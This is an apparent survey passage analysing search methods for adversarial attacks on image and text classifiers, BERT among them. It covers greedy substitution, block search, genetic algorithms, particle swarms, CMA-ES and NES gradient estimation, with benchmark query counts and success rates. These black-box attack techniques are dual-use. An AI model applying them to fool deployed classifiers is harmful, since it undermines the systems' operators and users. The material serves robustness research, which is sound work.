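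In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) tried to show that these conditions hold for some text classifiers. They defined $F(S)$ as the highest score the attacker can reach by choosing substitutes for the words in $S$. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as texts get longer. They therefore looked for networks on which greedy search has a guarantee.

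The usual greedy attack doesn't quite match the definition of $F(S)$, which requires the attacker to reconsider the substitute for every word in $S$ each time they add a word. The usual attack keeps the substitutes it has already chosen, so the guarantee applies directly only if each word has one substitute or its best substitute never depends on those chosen for other words.

Their first theorem concerns a convolutional network, which applies pattern detectors called filters to short windows of words. The network keeps each filter's strongest response and adds the responses up with weights. The theorem assumes that:

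- the score comes straight from this sum, without a softmax or dropout (random switching-off of units);
- the windows don't overlap;
- none of the weights in the sum is negative;
- no permitted substitute lowers the response of any filter.

These conditions are strict, but they are enough only when each word has a single substitute. Consider a network with three filters, none of which responds to the original text, whose score is the number of filters that respond. Word P has two substitutes, one that triggers filters 1 and 2 and another that triggers only filter 3. Word Q's substitute triggers filter 1, and word R's triggers filter 2. Changing P alone gives a score of 2, and also changing either Q or R leaves it at 2. Changing all three gives 3, because the attacker can now use P's other substitute. Changing R therefore adds nothing after P alone but adds 1 after P and Q, so returns increase.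 The published proof treats the difference between two maxima as the maximum of the differences, which is wrong here.

The second theorem concerns a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a hidden state. The state must be a single number, the weights that carry it forward must be positive, and the activation function must never decrease or get steeper as its input grows. With only one number to raise, the best substitute for a word doesn't depend on the other words, so extra substitutes cause no problem. But the common activation functions don't meet the last condition for all inputs. A ReLU gets steeper at zero, and the sigmoid and tanh functions get steeper as negative inputs rise toward zero.

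Lei and colleagues attacked two less restricted classifiers, a convolutional network with three-word windows and a recurrent network with 512 hidden units. They did not measure whether either network was submodular.

Their experiments on the convolutional network compared three ways of choosing words. The first used a linear approximation from the gradient, and the second was a greedy search that changed one word at a time. The third, their own method, picked the five words with the largest gradients, tried the combinations of substitutes for those words, kept the best one and repeated the process. All three methods chose from the same substitutes and could change up to 20% of the words.

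| Texts | Linear approximation | One word at a time | Five words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

Lei and colleagues offer an explanation for the last column that doesn't require words to reinforce each other. They left 5% dropout on during the attack, so the classifier's output varied at random from query to query. That noise could hide the effect of replacing one word, while the effect of replacing five was easier to detect. A fair test would turn dropout off and compare the two searches again. Even if searching combinations still did better, the result wouldn't show which kind of interaction was responsible, because searching combinations also helps when words overlap, as in the submodular example.

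### Greedy search on single pixels

Attackers have also used greedy search on images when they can see only the model's scores. An early case from 2017 is the attack by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. It works in rounds:

1. Pick 10% of the pixels at random.
2. Test each one by giving it an extreme value and recording the probability of the correct class.
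3. Change the five pixels whose tests lowered that probability most.
4. In the next round, test only pixels in small squares around those five.
5. Stop when the model makes an error, or after 150 rounds.

After the attack changes a pixel, it does not change that pixel again for 30 rounds. It never checks whether an earlier change is still useful.

On a CIFAR-10 network, the greedy attack raised the error rate from 11.65% to 97.63%, changing an average of 3.75% of the pixels in the images where it succeeded. The white-box one-step attack behind the panda picture raised the error rate to 70.69%. On larger images, the greedy attack sometimes did worse than the one-step attack. For a network trained on STL-10, whose images are 96 pixels wide, the greedy attack reached 52.65% and the one-step attack 87.16%. On the deepest of four ImageNet networks, the greedy attack reached 72.07% and the one-step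 attack 85.05%.

These comparisons are weak evidence about local optima because the two attacks worked under different limits. The greedy attack could change at most 750 pixels, but each by a lot, while the one-step attack changed every pixel a little. On CIFAR-10, greedy search was evidently good enough for nearly every image. On STL-10, it is unclear whether the failures came from the search or from the cap on pixels, because there is no exact solution to compare against.

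Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe the number of changed pixels as a bound on the number of queries. It can only be a lower bound, because the attack tests many pixels for each one it changes. After the first round, the five squares contain up to 605 pixels to test.

### Adding and removing blocks

The attack by Moon and colleagues lets the search undo its earlier choices. They noticed that PGD usually ends with nearly every pixel value at one edge of its permitted range, so they considered only the two edges, $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. The attacker chooses the set $S$ of values to raise and lowers all the others.

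The search starts with every value lowered. It repeatedly raises the value that increases the loss most, adding it to $S$, the set of raised values, until no single addition helps. It then removes members of $S$ for as long as removals help. If it alternates between adding and removing until neither increases the loss, the result is a local optimum for additions and removals.

Raising a value can lower the loss, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply. But if the loss is submodular and never negative, either the set the search finds or its complement (with raised and lowered values swapped) is guaranteed to reach at least a third of the highest possible loss.

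Since neural networks aren't submodular, Moon and colleagues extended the guarantee to functions that are nearly submodular. Their version subtracts a penalty equal to the worst violation of submodularity between any two changes, multiplied by a number that depends on how much the search's set overlaps with the best set. Their CIFAR-10 attack begins with 192 blocks. If each set contains 96 blocks and the two sets share 48, the multiplier is 9,168. The guarantee is then uninformative unless the worst violation is smaller than about one nine-thousandth of the best loss.

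Two shortcuts keep the number of queries manageable. The attack works on square blocks of values within one colour channel, starting with blocks 4 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet, and later splits each block into four. It also keeps a list of the gains it last measured, so it doesn't have to re-test every block at every step. It re-tests the block with the largest listed gain and accepts that block if its new gain still beats the other entries.

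Under submodularity, re-testing only the top block is safe because a block's old gain is never lower than its current one. Without submodularity, a block's gain can rise after it was last measured, so the search can overlook that block. If such a search had begun with B in the three-word example, the list would still show C's original gain of 0.05. The search would re-test A, find a gain of 0.20 and accept it without re-testing C, which would now add 0.50.

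Moon and colleagues compared the attack with 20 steps of white-box PGD and with two black-box methods, NES and Bandits, which estimate gradients from scores. They allowed 20,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network was adversarially trained. ImageNet pixel values ranged from 0 to 1.

| Images and limit | White-box PGD | NES | Bandits | Block search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
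| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.2% | 29.5% | 38.6% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet, 0.05 | 99.9% | 80.3% | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| ImageNet, 0.01 | 99.5% | 48.2% | 72.4% | 81.3% |

The block search also used the fewest queries on average, 1,261 on CIFAR-10 compared with 1,877 for Bandits. It keeps one candidate and improves it one block at a time, so these results suggest that a black-box attacker doesn't need a population of candidates.

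On ImageNet with the tightest limit, though, the attack missed at least 18% of the images, while PGD found errors for nearly all of them. Local optima are one possible reason. The attack may also have run out of queries before it reached small enough blocks. To save queries, it made only one pass of additions and removals at each block size, so it could stop before reaching a local optimum, where the guarantee would begin to apply.

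### How often changes reinforce each other

There is little direct evidence on how often real models behave like the three-word example. The proofs apply to simplified networks, and most of the experiments compare whole attacks instead of measuring how pairs of changes interact.

The most useful result on images comes from Moon and colleagues, who ran greedy search on 100 CIFAR-10 images with and without removals. Without removals, the loss was generally comparable to white-box PGD's, and allowing removals raised it only slightly. So on that network, being unable to undo early choices doesn't seem to have hurt the search much. But PGD is also a local method, and all three searches could have missed the same better optimum.

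For text, the low success of the linear approximation in Lei's experiments shows that adding up effects from one gradient is unreliable. Interactions between words may be part of the reason, but replacing even one word can move its embedding too far for the gradient to predict the result. In most of Yoo and colleagues' tests on reviews, a beam of eight beat full greedy search by only a few percentage points, which suggests that pairs like B and C seldom decide whether an attack succeeds. These tests can't rule out such pairs, because beam search also misses a pair when neither word scores well enough alone to stay in the beam.

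Researchers could measure how often the best pair of word substitutions leaves out the best single substitution by testing every single change and every pair on short texts. A 20-word text with five substitutes per word has 100 single changes and 4,750 pairs, so the test would take 4,850 queries per text, fewer than a beam search of width eight may use on one attack.

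## How population-based search works

Greedy search missed the best pair in the three-word example, but a population-based search can keep the texts with only B or only C changed and combine them later. Some of its steps explore by producing candidates unlike the current ones, while others exploit by concentrating on candidates that already score well.

### The genetic algorithm for text

Alzantot and colleagues built their attack around a mutation step called Perturb:

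1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms.
2. List up to eight words with similar meanings.
3. Keep the four that best fit the context, according to a language model.
4. Query the classifier on each of the four and keep the one that gives the highest probability of the wrong label the attacker wants.

That probability is the text's score, $F$. The full algorithm uses Perturb as follows:

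1. Apply Perturb to the original text 60 times, which gives 60 texts with one changed word each.
2. Stop if the classifier gives any of them the wrong label.
3. Copy the text with the highest score into the next generation unchanged.
4. For each of the other 59 places, draw two parents. Text $i$ has probability $F_i / \sum_j F_j$ of being drawn each time.
5. Build a child by taking each word from one parent or the other with equal probability. This is crossover.
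6. Apply Perturb to the child, then return to step 2 once all the places are full.

The search exploits by copying the best text and favouring parents with high scores. It explores when Perturb picks a word at random, although Perturb chooses the substitute greedily. Crossover can move the search from one basin to another, because a child of two very different parents may differ from both by many words. If the parents are nearly the same, the child will closely resemble them.

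Unlike greedy search, this kind of selection depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. A text that scores 0.30 is twice as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.15. With scores of 0.80 and 0.65, the gap is the same, but the better text is only 23% more likely to become a parent.

### How crossover finds B and C

If one parent has only B changed and the other has only C changed, the child inherits each change independently with probability 1/2, so it has both with probability 1/4. It is equally likely to have only B changed, only C changed, or neither.

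Parents with higher scores can be less useful. If one parent has words A and B changed and the other has A and C changed, every child will have A changed, so crossover can never produce a text with only B and C changed. It can produce a text with all three words changed, which exceeds the limit of two. Yoo and colleagues found that the original genetic and particle swarm attacks did not check for such violations after crossover, and added a check to their own versions.

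If the population contains equal numbers of A, B and C, their scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 add up to 0.65. The share of children with exactly B and C changed is then

$$2 \times \frac{0.20}{0.65} \times \frac{0.15}{0.65} \times \frac{1}{4} \approx 3.6\%.$$

With 59 children, the chance that crossover produces the pair at least once is 88%.

Mutation does even better here, producing both B and C in about 11% of children. About 34% of the children have only B or only C changed, and changing one of the three words at random completes the pair a third of the time.

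Crossover is more useful in a long text. Suppose a text has 100 words with one substitute each, and all 60 members of the population score about the same. If ten members have word B changed and ten others have word C changed, crossover produces both changes together in 1.4% of children and mutation does so in 0.3%. If only one member has B changed and one other has C changed, the figures are 0.01% and 0.03%, so crossover becomes the better way to combine the changes once both have spread through the population.

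The genetic algorithm is still inefficient on the three-word example. An exhaustive search needs only seven queries, fewer than the genetic algorithm uses to fill its first generation.

### Premature convergence

Selection can eliminate a useful change before crossover can use it. Suppose the algorithm starts with equal numbers of A, B and C and repeatedly copies texts in proportion to their scores, with no crossover or mutation. The table gives each text's share after one, five and ten rounds of selection. The last column shows how often crossover would produce B and C if it used those texts as parents.

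| Rounds of selection | A | B | C | Children with B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2% | 30.8% | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 86.0% | 11.3% | 2.7% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.0008% |

By the tenth round, a population of 60 would probably contain no copy of C, although C is half of the best pair. This is premature convergence, in which the candidates become nearly identical before the search has found a strong one. Crossover between identical parents only copies them, so the search then depends on mutation.

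Populations also lose diversity by chance. If all 60 texts in a population have the same score and the algorithm draws 60 copies at random, about 37% of the texts are never copied. In a population of $N$, the probability that two randomly drawn members differ falls on average to $1 - 1/N$ of its previous value each round. After 20 rounds, a population of 60 keeps about 71% of its initial diversity by this measure, and a population of ten keeps about 12%.

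A larger population delays both kinds of loss but leaves fewer rounds for improvement. At five queries per child, a budget of 6,000 queries allows 20 rounds with 60 members or two rounds with 600.

Mutation can restore lost changes, but too much of it destroys good combinations. Suppose an attack depends on ten particular words and each word mutates independently. At a mutation rate of 1% per word, 90% of copies keep all ten words, but at 20% only 11% do.

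Indirect evidence suggests that the genetic attack on text often repeats computations. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) report that storing earlier results makes the attack five times as fast in *TextAttack*, a software library for such attacks. Loss of diversity would explain many of the repeats, but short texts also produce duplicates from the start because they offer few possible changes.

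### Particle swarms

A particle swarm moves its existing candidates instead of breeding new ones. Each candidate, or particle, has a position $x$ and a velocity $v$. The algorithm stores the best position $p$ that each particle has visited and the best position $q$ that any particle has visited. For each coordinate $d$, the standard update is

$$v_d \leftarrow \omega v_d + c_1 r_1 (p_d - x_d) + c_2 r_2 (q_d - x_d), \qquad x_d \leftarrow x_d + v_d.$$

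The constant $\omega$ sets how much of the old velocity remains, $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the strength of the two pulls, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The pulls exploit good positions, while the old velocity and the random numbers make the particle explore around and beyond them.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose one particle is at rest on the weaker peak at 0.5, where the loss is −0.1. A second particle has found a loss of −0.04 at −0.65. Neither position causes an error, but the second is the best so far and pulls the first particle to the left. If $c_2 = 2$ and $r_2 = 0.6$, the first particle moves by 1.2 times the distance between the two positions, which takes it across the valley to −0.88 in one move. The loss there is 0.38, so the attack succeeds.

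The same rule can also pull a particle out of the better basin. If the second particle had reached only −0.5, its loss would be −0.32 and the weaker peak would be the best known position. With the same numbers, the second particle would jump to 0.7. If all the particles come to rest at the best known position, both pulls are zero and the swarm stays there, even if a small step would raise the loss.

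Zang and colleagues adapted the method to text, where a position is a whole sentence and each coordinate is a word. They start with 60 copies of the original sentence and change one random word in each. Every round then has three steps:

1. With probability $P_i$, move the particle towards its own best sentence by copying words from it. The chance of copying word $d$ is $1/(1+e^{-v_d})$.
2. With probability $P_g$, do the same with the swarm's best sentence.
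3. Change another word at random, with a probability that falls as more words differ from the original. It is 50% when a quarter of the words have changed and zero when half have.

Over the run, $P_i$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and $P_g$ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the particles gradually gather around the swarm's best sentence.

The velocity update for text is

$$v_d \leftarrow \omega v_d + (1-\omega)\left[I(p_d, x_d) + I(q_d, x_d)\right],$$

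where the paper defines $I$ as 1 if two words are the same and −1 if they differ. These values seem to be the wrong way round. If a word keeps differing from both best sentences, its velocity approaches −2, and the chance of copying a better word is only 12%. Swapping the two values would raise it to 88%, which fits the stated aim of moving towards the best sentences.

In the three-word example, the swarm's best sentence at first has only A changed. Copying words from it into a particle with only B changed cannot produce a sentence with both B and C changed. The change to C must come from mutation, unless the particle's own best sentence already has it.

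This mutation step takes many queries because, as Yoo and colleagues describe it, the algorithm tries every single-word change to each particle before sampling one. For 20 words with five substitutes each, that is 100 queries per particle per round, compared with five per child in the genetic algorithm. With 60 members and 20 rounds, the particle swarm needs up to 120,000 queries and the genetic algorithm up to 6,000, while a beam search of width eight would need at most 7,700.

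### Differential evolution

Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price's differential evolution (1997) uses the distances between candidates to decide how far to move. In its basic form, it updates each candidate $x_i$ in three steps:

1. Pick three other candidates at random and compute $u = x_a + F(x_b - x_c)$, where $F$ here is a constant, often about 0.5.
2. Build a child that takes each coordinate from $u$ with a fixed probability and otherwise keeps the coordinate of $x_i$. At least one coordinate must come from $u$.
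3. Replace $x_i$ with the child if the child scores at least as well.

The first two steps explore and the third exploits. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the population is at 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.9. All four candidates are in the basin of the weaker peak. To update the first, the algorithm might compute

$$u = -0.3 + 0.5 \times (0.1 - 0.9) = -0.7.$$

The loss at −0.7 is 0.05, so the model makes an error. Adding a difference to a candidate has moved the search into a basin that no member had visited.

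This becomes harder as the candidates move closer together. If they all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the largest possible difference is 0.1, and with $F = 0.5$ every new candidate falls between 0.40 and 0.60. The search can then refine the weaker peak but can't leave it. The replacement rule delays this clustering. Each child competes only with the candidate it would replace, so a strong candidate can't fill the population with copies of itself, as it can in the genetic algorithm.

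Images also have too many dimensions for these differences to cover. The differences between 60 candidates span at most 59 dimensions, while a small colour image has 3,072. Mixing coordinates in the second step lets the search move outside those 59 dimensions, but such moves no longer follow differences between whole candidates. The one-pixel attack avoids most of this problem by using differential evolution to choose only one pixel's location and colour.

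### CMA-ES

Evolution strategies create candidates by adding random noise to a central point, and many also adjust the noise as they go. Covariance matrix adaptation, or CMA-ES, is the state of the art among them for continuous problems, according to *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026). Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes a cloud of candidates with centre $m$, overall width $\sigma$ and shape $C$, a matrix that records how changes in different coordinates go together. For an attacker who wants a high loss, a simplified version of each round is:

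1. Draw $\lambda$ candidates $x_k = m + \sigma y_k$, where $y_k$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $C$.
2. Rank them by loss and move the centre to a weighted average of the best $\mu$:

$$m \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i x_{(i)}.$$

3. Stretch the cloud in the directions that led to good candidates:

$$C \leftarrow (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\, C + c_1\, p p^{\top} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_{(i)} y_{(i)}^{\top}.$$

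4. Adjust the width:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\left[\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\lVert p_\sigma \rVert}{E_0} - 1\right)\right].$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are largest for the best candidates. The vectors $p$ and $p_\sigma$ are running totals of the centre's recent moves, and $E_0$ is the average length $p_\sigma$ would have if selection were random. When recent moves point the same way, $p_\sigma$ is long and the cloud widens, and when they cancel out, the cloud shrinks. The constants $c_1$, $c_\mu$, $c_\sigma$ and $d_\sigma$ control the speed of these changes.

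The sampling step explores, and the other steps exploit the results. A wide cloud can reach another basin, but the centre moves there only if enough of the best candidates are in that basin. In the one-dimensional example, a cloud centred at 0 with a width of 0.3 puts about 1.2% of its samples among the errors on the left. The chance of finding an error in the first round is 12% with ten samples and 72% with 100.

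Hansen likewise advises that large populations help avoid local optima, while small ones usually converge faster. He adds that adjusting the cloud's width keeps it from shrinking too early but doesn't prevent the search from ending at a local optimum. He doesn't make the global optimum the goal, because finding it is often neither feasible nor relevant in practice.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of candidates, so the steep sigmoid from the one-dimensional example would not affect it, but rounded scores would.

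The method scales poorly to images with many pixels. For 3,072 pixel values, $C$ has about 4.7 million distinct entries. At Hansen's recommended learning rate, the third term in the update of $C$ needs roughly $4 \times 3{,}072^2$, or 38 million, queries to replace most of the old information. The method can learn a single important direction much faster through the running total $p$.

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared three evolution strategies on image classifiers. All three usually fooled the networks easily, and the choice of strategy mattered mainly in harder settings.

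### A population of candidates or a cloud of samples

Genetic algorithms, particle swarms and differential evolution keep individual candidates from one round to the next, so different candidates can stay in different basins.

After each round, CMA-ES discards its samples and keeps only the settings of its cloud. A single Gaussian cloud has one centre, so it can't stay concentrated in two separate basins. In the one-dimensional example, its best samples might be at −0.65 and 0.5, with losses of −0.04 and −0.1. Their average is −0.075, where the loss is worse, at −0.42. Consensus-based optimisation falls between the two types because it keeps individual particles but pulls them all towards one weighted average.

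Natural evolution strategies (NES) also use a cloud of samples. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, describe them as updating a search distribution instead of maintaining a population of points. For losses with many peaks, the researchers suggest distributions with heavier tails. A Gaussian puts about one sample in 1.7 million more than five widths from its centre, while a Cauchy puts about one in eight that far out. The researchers also use restarts on such problems, as attackers do with PGD.

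### The NES estimator

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a version of NES in which the cloud keeps the same shape and width and only its centre moves. If $x$ is the centre and $u$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each pixel, the attacker tries to raise the average loss over the cloud:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}[L(x + \sigma u)] = \int L(z)\, \pi(z \mid x)\, dz.$$

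Here $\pi$ is the Gaussian density, $z = x + \sigma u$ is a sample, and $L$ stands for the loss at that sample. Only $\pi$ depends on $x$ in the integral, so

$$\nabla J(x) = \int L(z)\, \nabla_x \pi(z \mid x)\, dz = \int L(z)\, \pi(z \mid x)\, \nabla_x \log \pi(z \mid x)\, dz.$$

For this Gaussian, $\nabla_x \log \pi(z \mid x) = (z-x)/\sigma^2 = u/\sigma$, which gives

$$\nabla J(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}[L(x + \sigma u)\, u].$$

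The attacker can estimate this from scores alone. Taking noise in opposite pairs, as SPSA does, makes the estimate more stable:

$$g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x - \sigma u_i)\right] u_i.$$

If the loss is smooth and $\sigma$ is small, the difference in brackets is close to $2\sigma$ times the slope in direction $u_i$. Therefore

$$g \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i u_i^{\top} \nabla L(x).$$

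The average of $u_i u_i^{\top}$ over all possible noise is the identity matrix, so $g$ equals $\nabla L(x)$ on average. The attacker uses the samples to estimate the gradient at one point, $x$, and then takes an ordinary PGD step with the sign of $g$.

With small noise, NES can get stuck in the same local optima as PGD. If it starts at 0.1 in the one-dimensional example, it measures a slope of 0.6 to the right and climbs to the weaker peak. Ilyas and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.001 and $\epsilon$ to 0.05, so a typical noise value was a fiftieth of the permitted change. They consider NES closer to traditional gradient methods than to evolutionary algorithms.

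They also used a population size of 50 on images with 268,203 values. With so few random directions, the estimate $g$ is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine of only about 0.01. Its error might move the search off a shallow peak by accident, but it carries no information about where better peaks are.

The "natural" part of NES, which rescales the gradient, makes no difference to this attack. Wierstra and colleagues use it to prevent unstable steps as the cloud changes shape and width. For a fixed round cloud, it only multiplies $g$ by $\sigma^2$, which leaves the sign of $g$ unchanged.

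### Larger noise smooths the loss

When $\sigma$ is large, NES follows the slope of the average loss over a wide region, which may differ from the slope at the centre. This averaging can remove a local optimum. Suppose the attacker clips every sample in the one-dimensional example to the range from −1 to 1. At $\delta = 0$, the average loss rises to the right with a slope of 0.19 when $\sigma = 0.3$, but it rises to the left when $\sigma = 0.5$. With the larger noise, ascent from 0 reaches the global optimum at −1.

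The good basin grows from 30% of the interval on the original loss to about 60% with $\sigma = 0.5$. With $\sigma = 1$, the average loss rises to the left everywhere, so every starting point leads to −1.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) draws the same distinction for problems with many dimensions. In these problems, NES-like gradient estimates resemble those from finite differences, but both match the true gradient only if the noise is small.

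Smoothing also helps on plateaus. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the estimator for functions without a usable gradient, such as those with steps. On the rounded sigmoid loss, samples very close to 0 all have the same loss, but with $\sigma = 0.5$ about 11% of samples fall outside the plateau and show which direction to move.

But averaging also hides narrow peaks. A peak's effect on the average depends on its width as well as its height, so a tall peak that is much narrower than the cloud may disappear. The errors that PGD misses may lie on such peaks. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) reports experiments in which evolution strategies favoured regions where solutions still worked after random changes. An attacker who needs only one error may not want this preference.

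The attacker also has to choose $\sigma$ without knowing how wide the basins are. According to *Variance Reduction for Evolution Strategies via Structured Control Variates* (2019), the smoothed objective is often easier to climb than the original, but its gradient is a biased estimate of the original gradient. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) treats the noise variance as a setting to tune.

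Vitrack Tamam and colleagues claim that evolution strategies often bypass local optima. Their attack adjusts the centre and width of a single Gaussian cloud. The claim is plausible while the cloud is wide enough to reach across valleys in the loss, but once the cloud shrinks, the attack follows the gradient at its centre.

### What convergence theorems guarantee

Some population-based methods are certain to find the global optimum if they run forever. Günter Rudolph proved in 1994 that a standard genetic algorithm with mutation has this guarantee if it always keeps its best candidate, but not if it can lose that candidate.

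Suppose the search space is finite and every round has at least probability $p > 0$ of producing the global optimum, whatever the current population. The chance of missing it for $t$ rounds is then at most $(1-p)^t$, which approaches zero as $t$ grows. If the search always keeps its best candidate, it cannot lose the optimum after finding it.

Random guessing also satisfies the theorem's conditions. Suppose a 20-word text has five substitutes per word, and we know only that each new candidate has at least a one in 3.7 quadrillion chance of being the best version. We would then need about 11 quadrillion candidates to guarantee a 95% chance of finding it. A genetic algorithm may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

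The text attack by Alzantot's group may not meet the conditions. It keeps the best text, but Perturb picks only the substitute that raises the score most. If the best permitted text contains a substitute that Perturb never picks, the attack can't produce that text. The attack also stops after 20 rounds.

Other theorems, including the one in *Global linear convergence of Evolution Strategies with recombination on scaling-invariant functions* (2021), describe how quickly an evolution strategy approaches an optimum. Linear convergence means that the distance to the optimum shrinks by about the same factor each round, and "global" means that this holds for any starting point. On a scaling-invariant function, moving all candidates proportionally closer to the optimum doesn't change their ranking. A continuous function of this kind with a single best point has no other local optima, so the theorem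 doesn't show how well evolution strategies escape them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible problem. Let $d_m$ be the sequence of scores that an algorithm sees in its first $m$ queries. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2),$$

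where the sum runs over every function $f$ from a finite set of candidates to a finite set of scores. The theorem counts only queries to new candidates.

Suppose there are three candidates and each can score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible functions. An attacker who queries any two candidates finds a 1 for six of the eight functions. It doesn't matter which candidate the attacker queries first or whether the first score influences the second choice, because over all eight functions, knowing one candidate's score doesn't help predict another's.

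No argument can show that population-based search is better than greedy search on every problem. Any advantage must come from the structure of the losses that attackers face. For example, if changes that help separately also tend to help together, crossover can make progress by combining them.

The theorem does not imply that all attacks work equally well on neural networks. Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed in 2001 that it holds for a set of equally likely functions exactly when shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set. Shuffling a trained classifier's losses would give nearly identical images unrelated losses. Real classifiers don't behave this way, so PGD can use gradients and comparing neighbouring candidates is useful.

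Repeated queries can also make two algorithms differ in practice. An algorithm that revisits candidates without storing their scores wastes part of its query budget, and the genetic attack on text appears to do this often. The theorem doesn't account for this waste because it counts only new candidates.

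## Comparisons on text

The 2018 genetic attack on film reviews was weaker evidence for population-based search than it first appeared, because the greedy baseline chose words at random. When researchers later compared genetic algorithms with better greedy and local searches, their advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. Particle swarms have done better, mostly on long texts and with very many queries.

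### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The choice of permitted substitutes often affects an attack's success more than the search method does. Yoo and colleagues ran one genetic algorithm against one BERT model on 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, the source of the "runner" example. The attack succeeded on 20.0% of pairs when the substitutes were close neighbours in a word embedding, 52.2% when they came from WordNet, a database of synonyms, and 89.0% when they came from HowNet, a database that describes words by small units of meaning called sememes. With the embedding substitutes, the success rates of the best and worst of ten search methods differed by less than two percentage points.

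Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same algorithm on the same dataset. Alzantot and colleagues reported a 70% success rate for the genetic algorithm on SNLI, Zang and colleagues reported 44%, and Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) reported 34% in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*. The three groups attacked different classifiers under different rules. For this reason, *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples*, a page in the TextAttack library's documentation, recommends against comparing attacks as published.

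A fair comparison also uses the same query budget for each search, or at least reports success at several budgets. Otherwise an attack can look better only because it queried the model more often.

Zang's group tuned the swarm's settings on validation data but ran the other search methods with the settings their inventors recommended. The genetic algorithm's settings came from attacks on other classifiers, so similar tuning might have improved its results.

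Every search in a comparison should stop under the same rule. The genetic algorithm usually stops after 20 rounds, while greedy search continues until it has no permitted change left. Zang and colleagues end a search as soon as the model misclassifies the text, then reject the result if more than a quarter of the words have changed, even if restoring some of the original words could have brought it within the limit.

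### What each search can cost

Suppose each word in a text has 10 substitutes, and the population-based searches keep 60 candidates for 20 rounds. If we treat the growth rates that Yoo and colleagues give as exact counts, the most that each search can use is:

| Search | 20 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy by word importance | 220 | 1,100 |
| Full greedy | 2,100 | 50,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | 12,000 | 12,000 |
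| Beam search, width 8 | 15,400 | 397,000 |
| Particle swarm | 240,000 | 1,200,000 |

For 20 words with 10 substitutes each, importance ranking takes 20 queries to rank the words and 200 to test their substitutes. Full greedy search tests 200 changes at the first step, 190 at the second and so on.

The genetic algorithm's query count doesn't depend on the text's length, because it mutates one word per child. From 49 words upwards, full greedy search can use more queries than the genetic algorithm. But 20 rounds of mutating random words may not be enough for a long text.

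Actual attacks usually use far fewer queries, since they stop at the first error and many words have few substitutes or none.

### The 2020 benchmark

Yoo and colleagues compared the searches on Yelp reviews, short film reviews and SNLI. Within each comparison, every search used the same substitutes and constraints. They attacked BERT on all three datasets and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on the two review datasets. They did this with three sources of substitutes, for a total of 15 comparisons. The table shows success rates against BERT for two of the three sources, with average query counts in brackets.

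| Search | Yelp, embedding | Yelp, WordNet | Film reviews, embedding | Film reviews, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy by word importance (deletion) | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 17.0% (29) | 54.0% (40) |
| Full greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 20.6% (35) | 59.4% (69) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 21.8% (175) | 65.8% (303) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 21.8% (516) | 65.6% (1,063) |
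| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 21.8% (2,413) | 65.4% (2,078) |

On the short film reviews, the population-based methods had no advantage over beam search. With embedding substitutes, beam search, the genetic algorithm and the swarm each succeeded on 21.8% of the 500 reviews, and beam search used the fewest queries.

The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than full greedy search in all nine comparisons on short texts, but a lower one in five of the six on Yelp. It beat beam search with a width of eight in only one of 15 comparisons, by 0.4 points, and used more queries in 11 of them. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the genetic algorithm generally has a lower success rate than beam search and uses more queries.

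The swarm used about six times as many queries as beam search, and its success rate was 1.2 points higher on average. Nearly all of this difference came from Yelp, where the gap averaged 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 points on the short texts.

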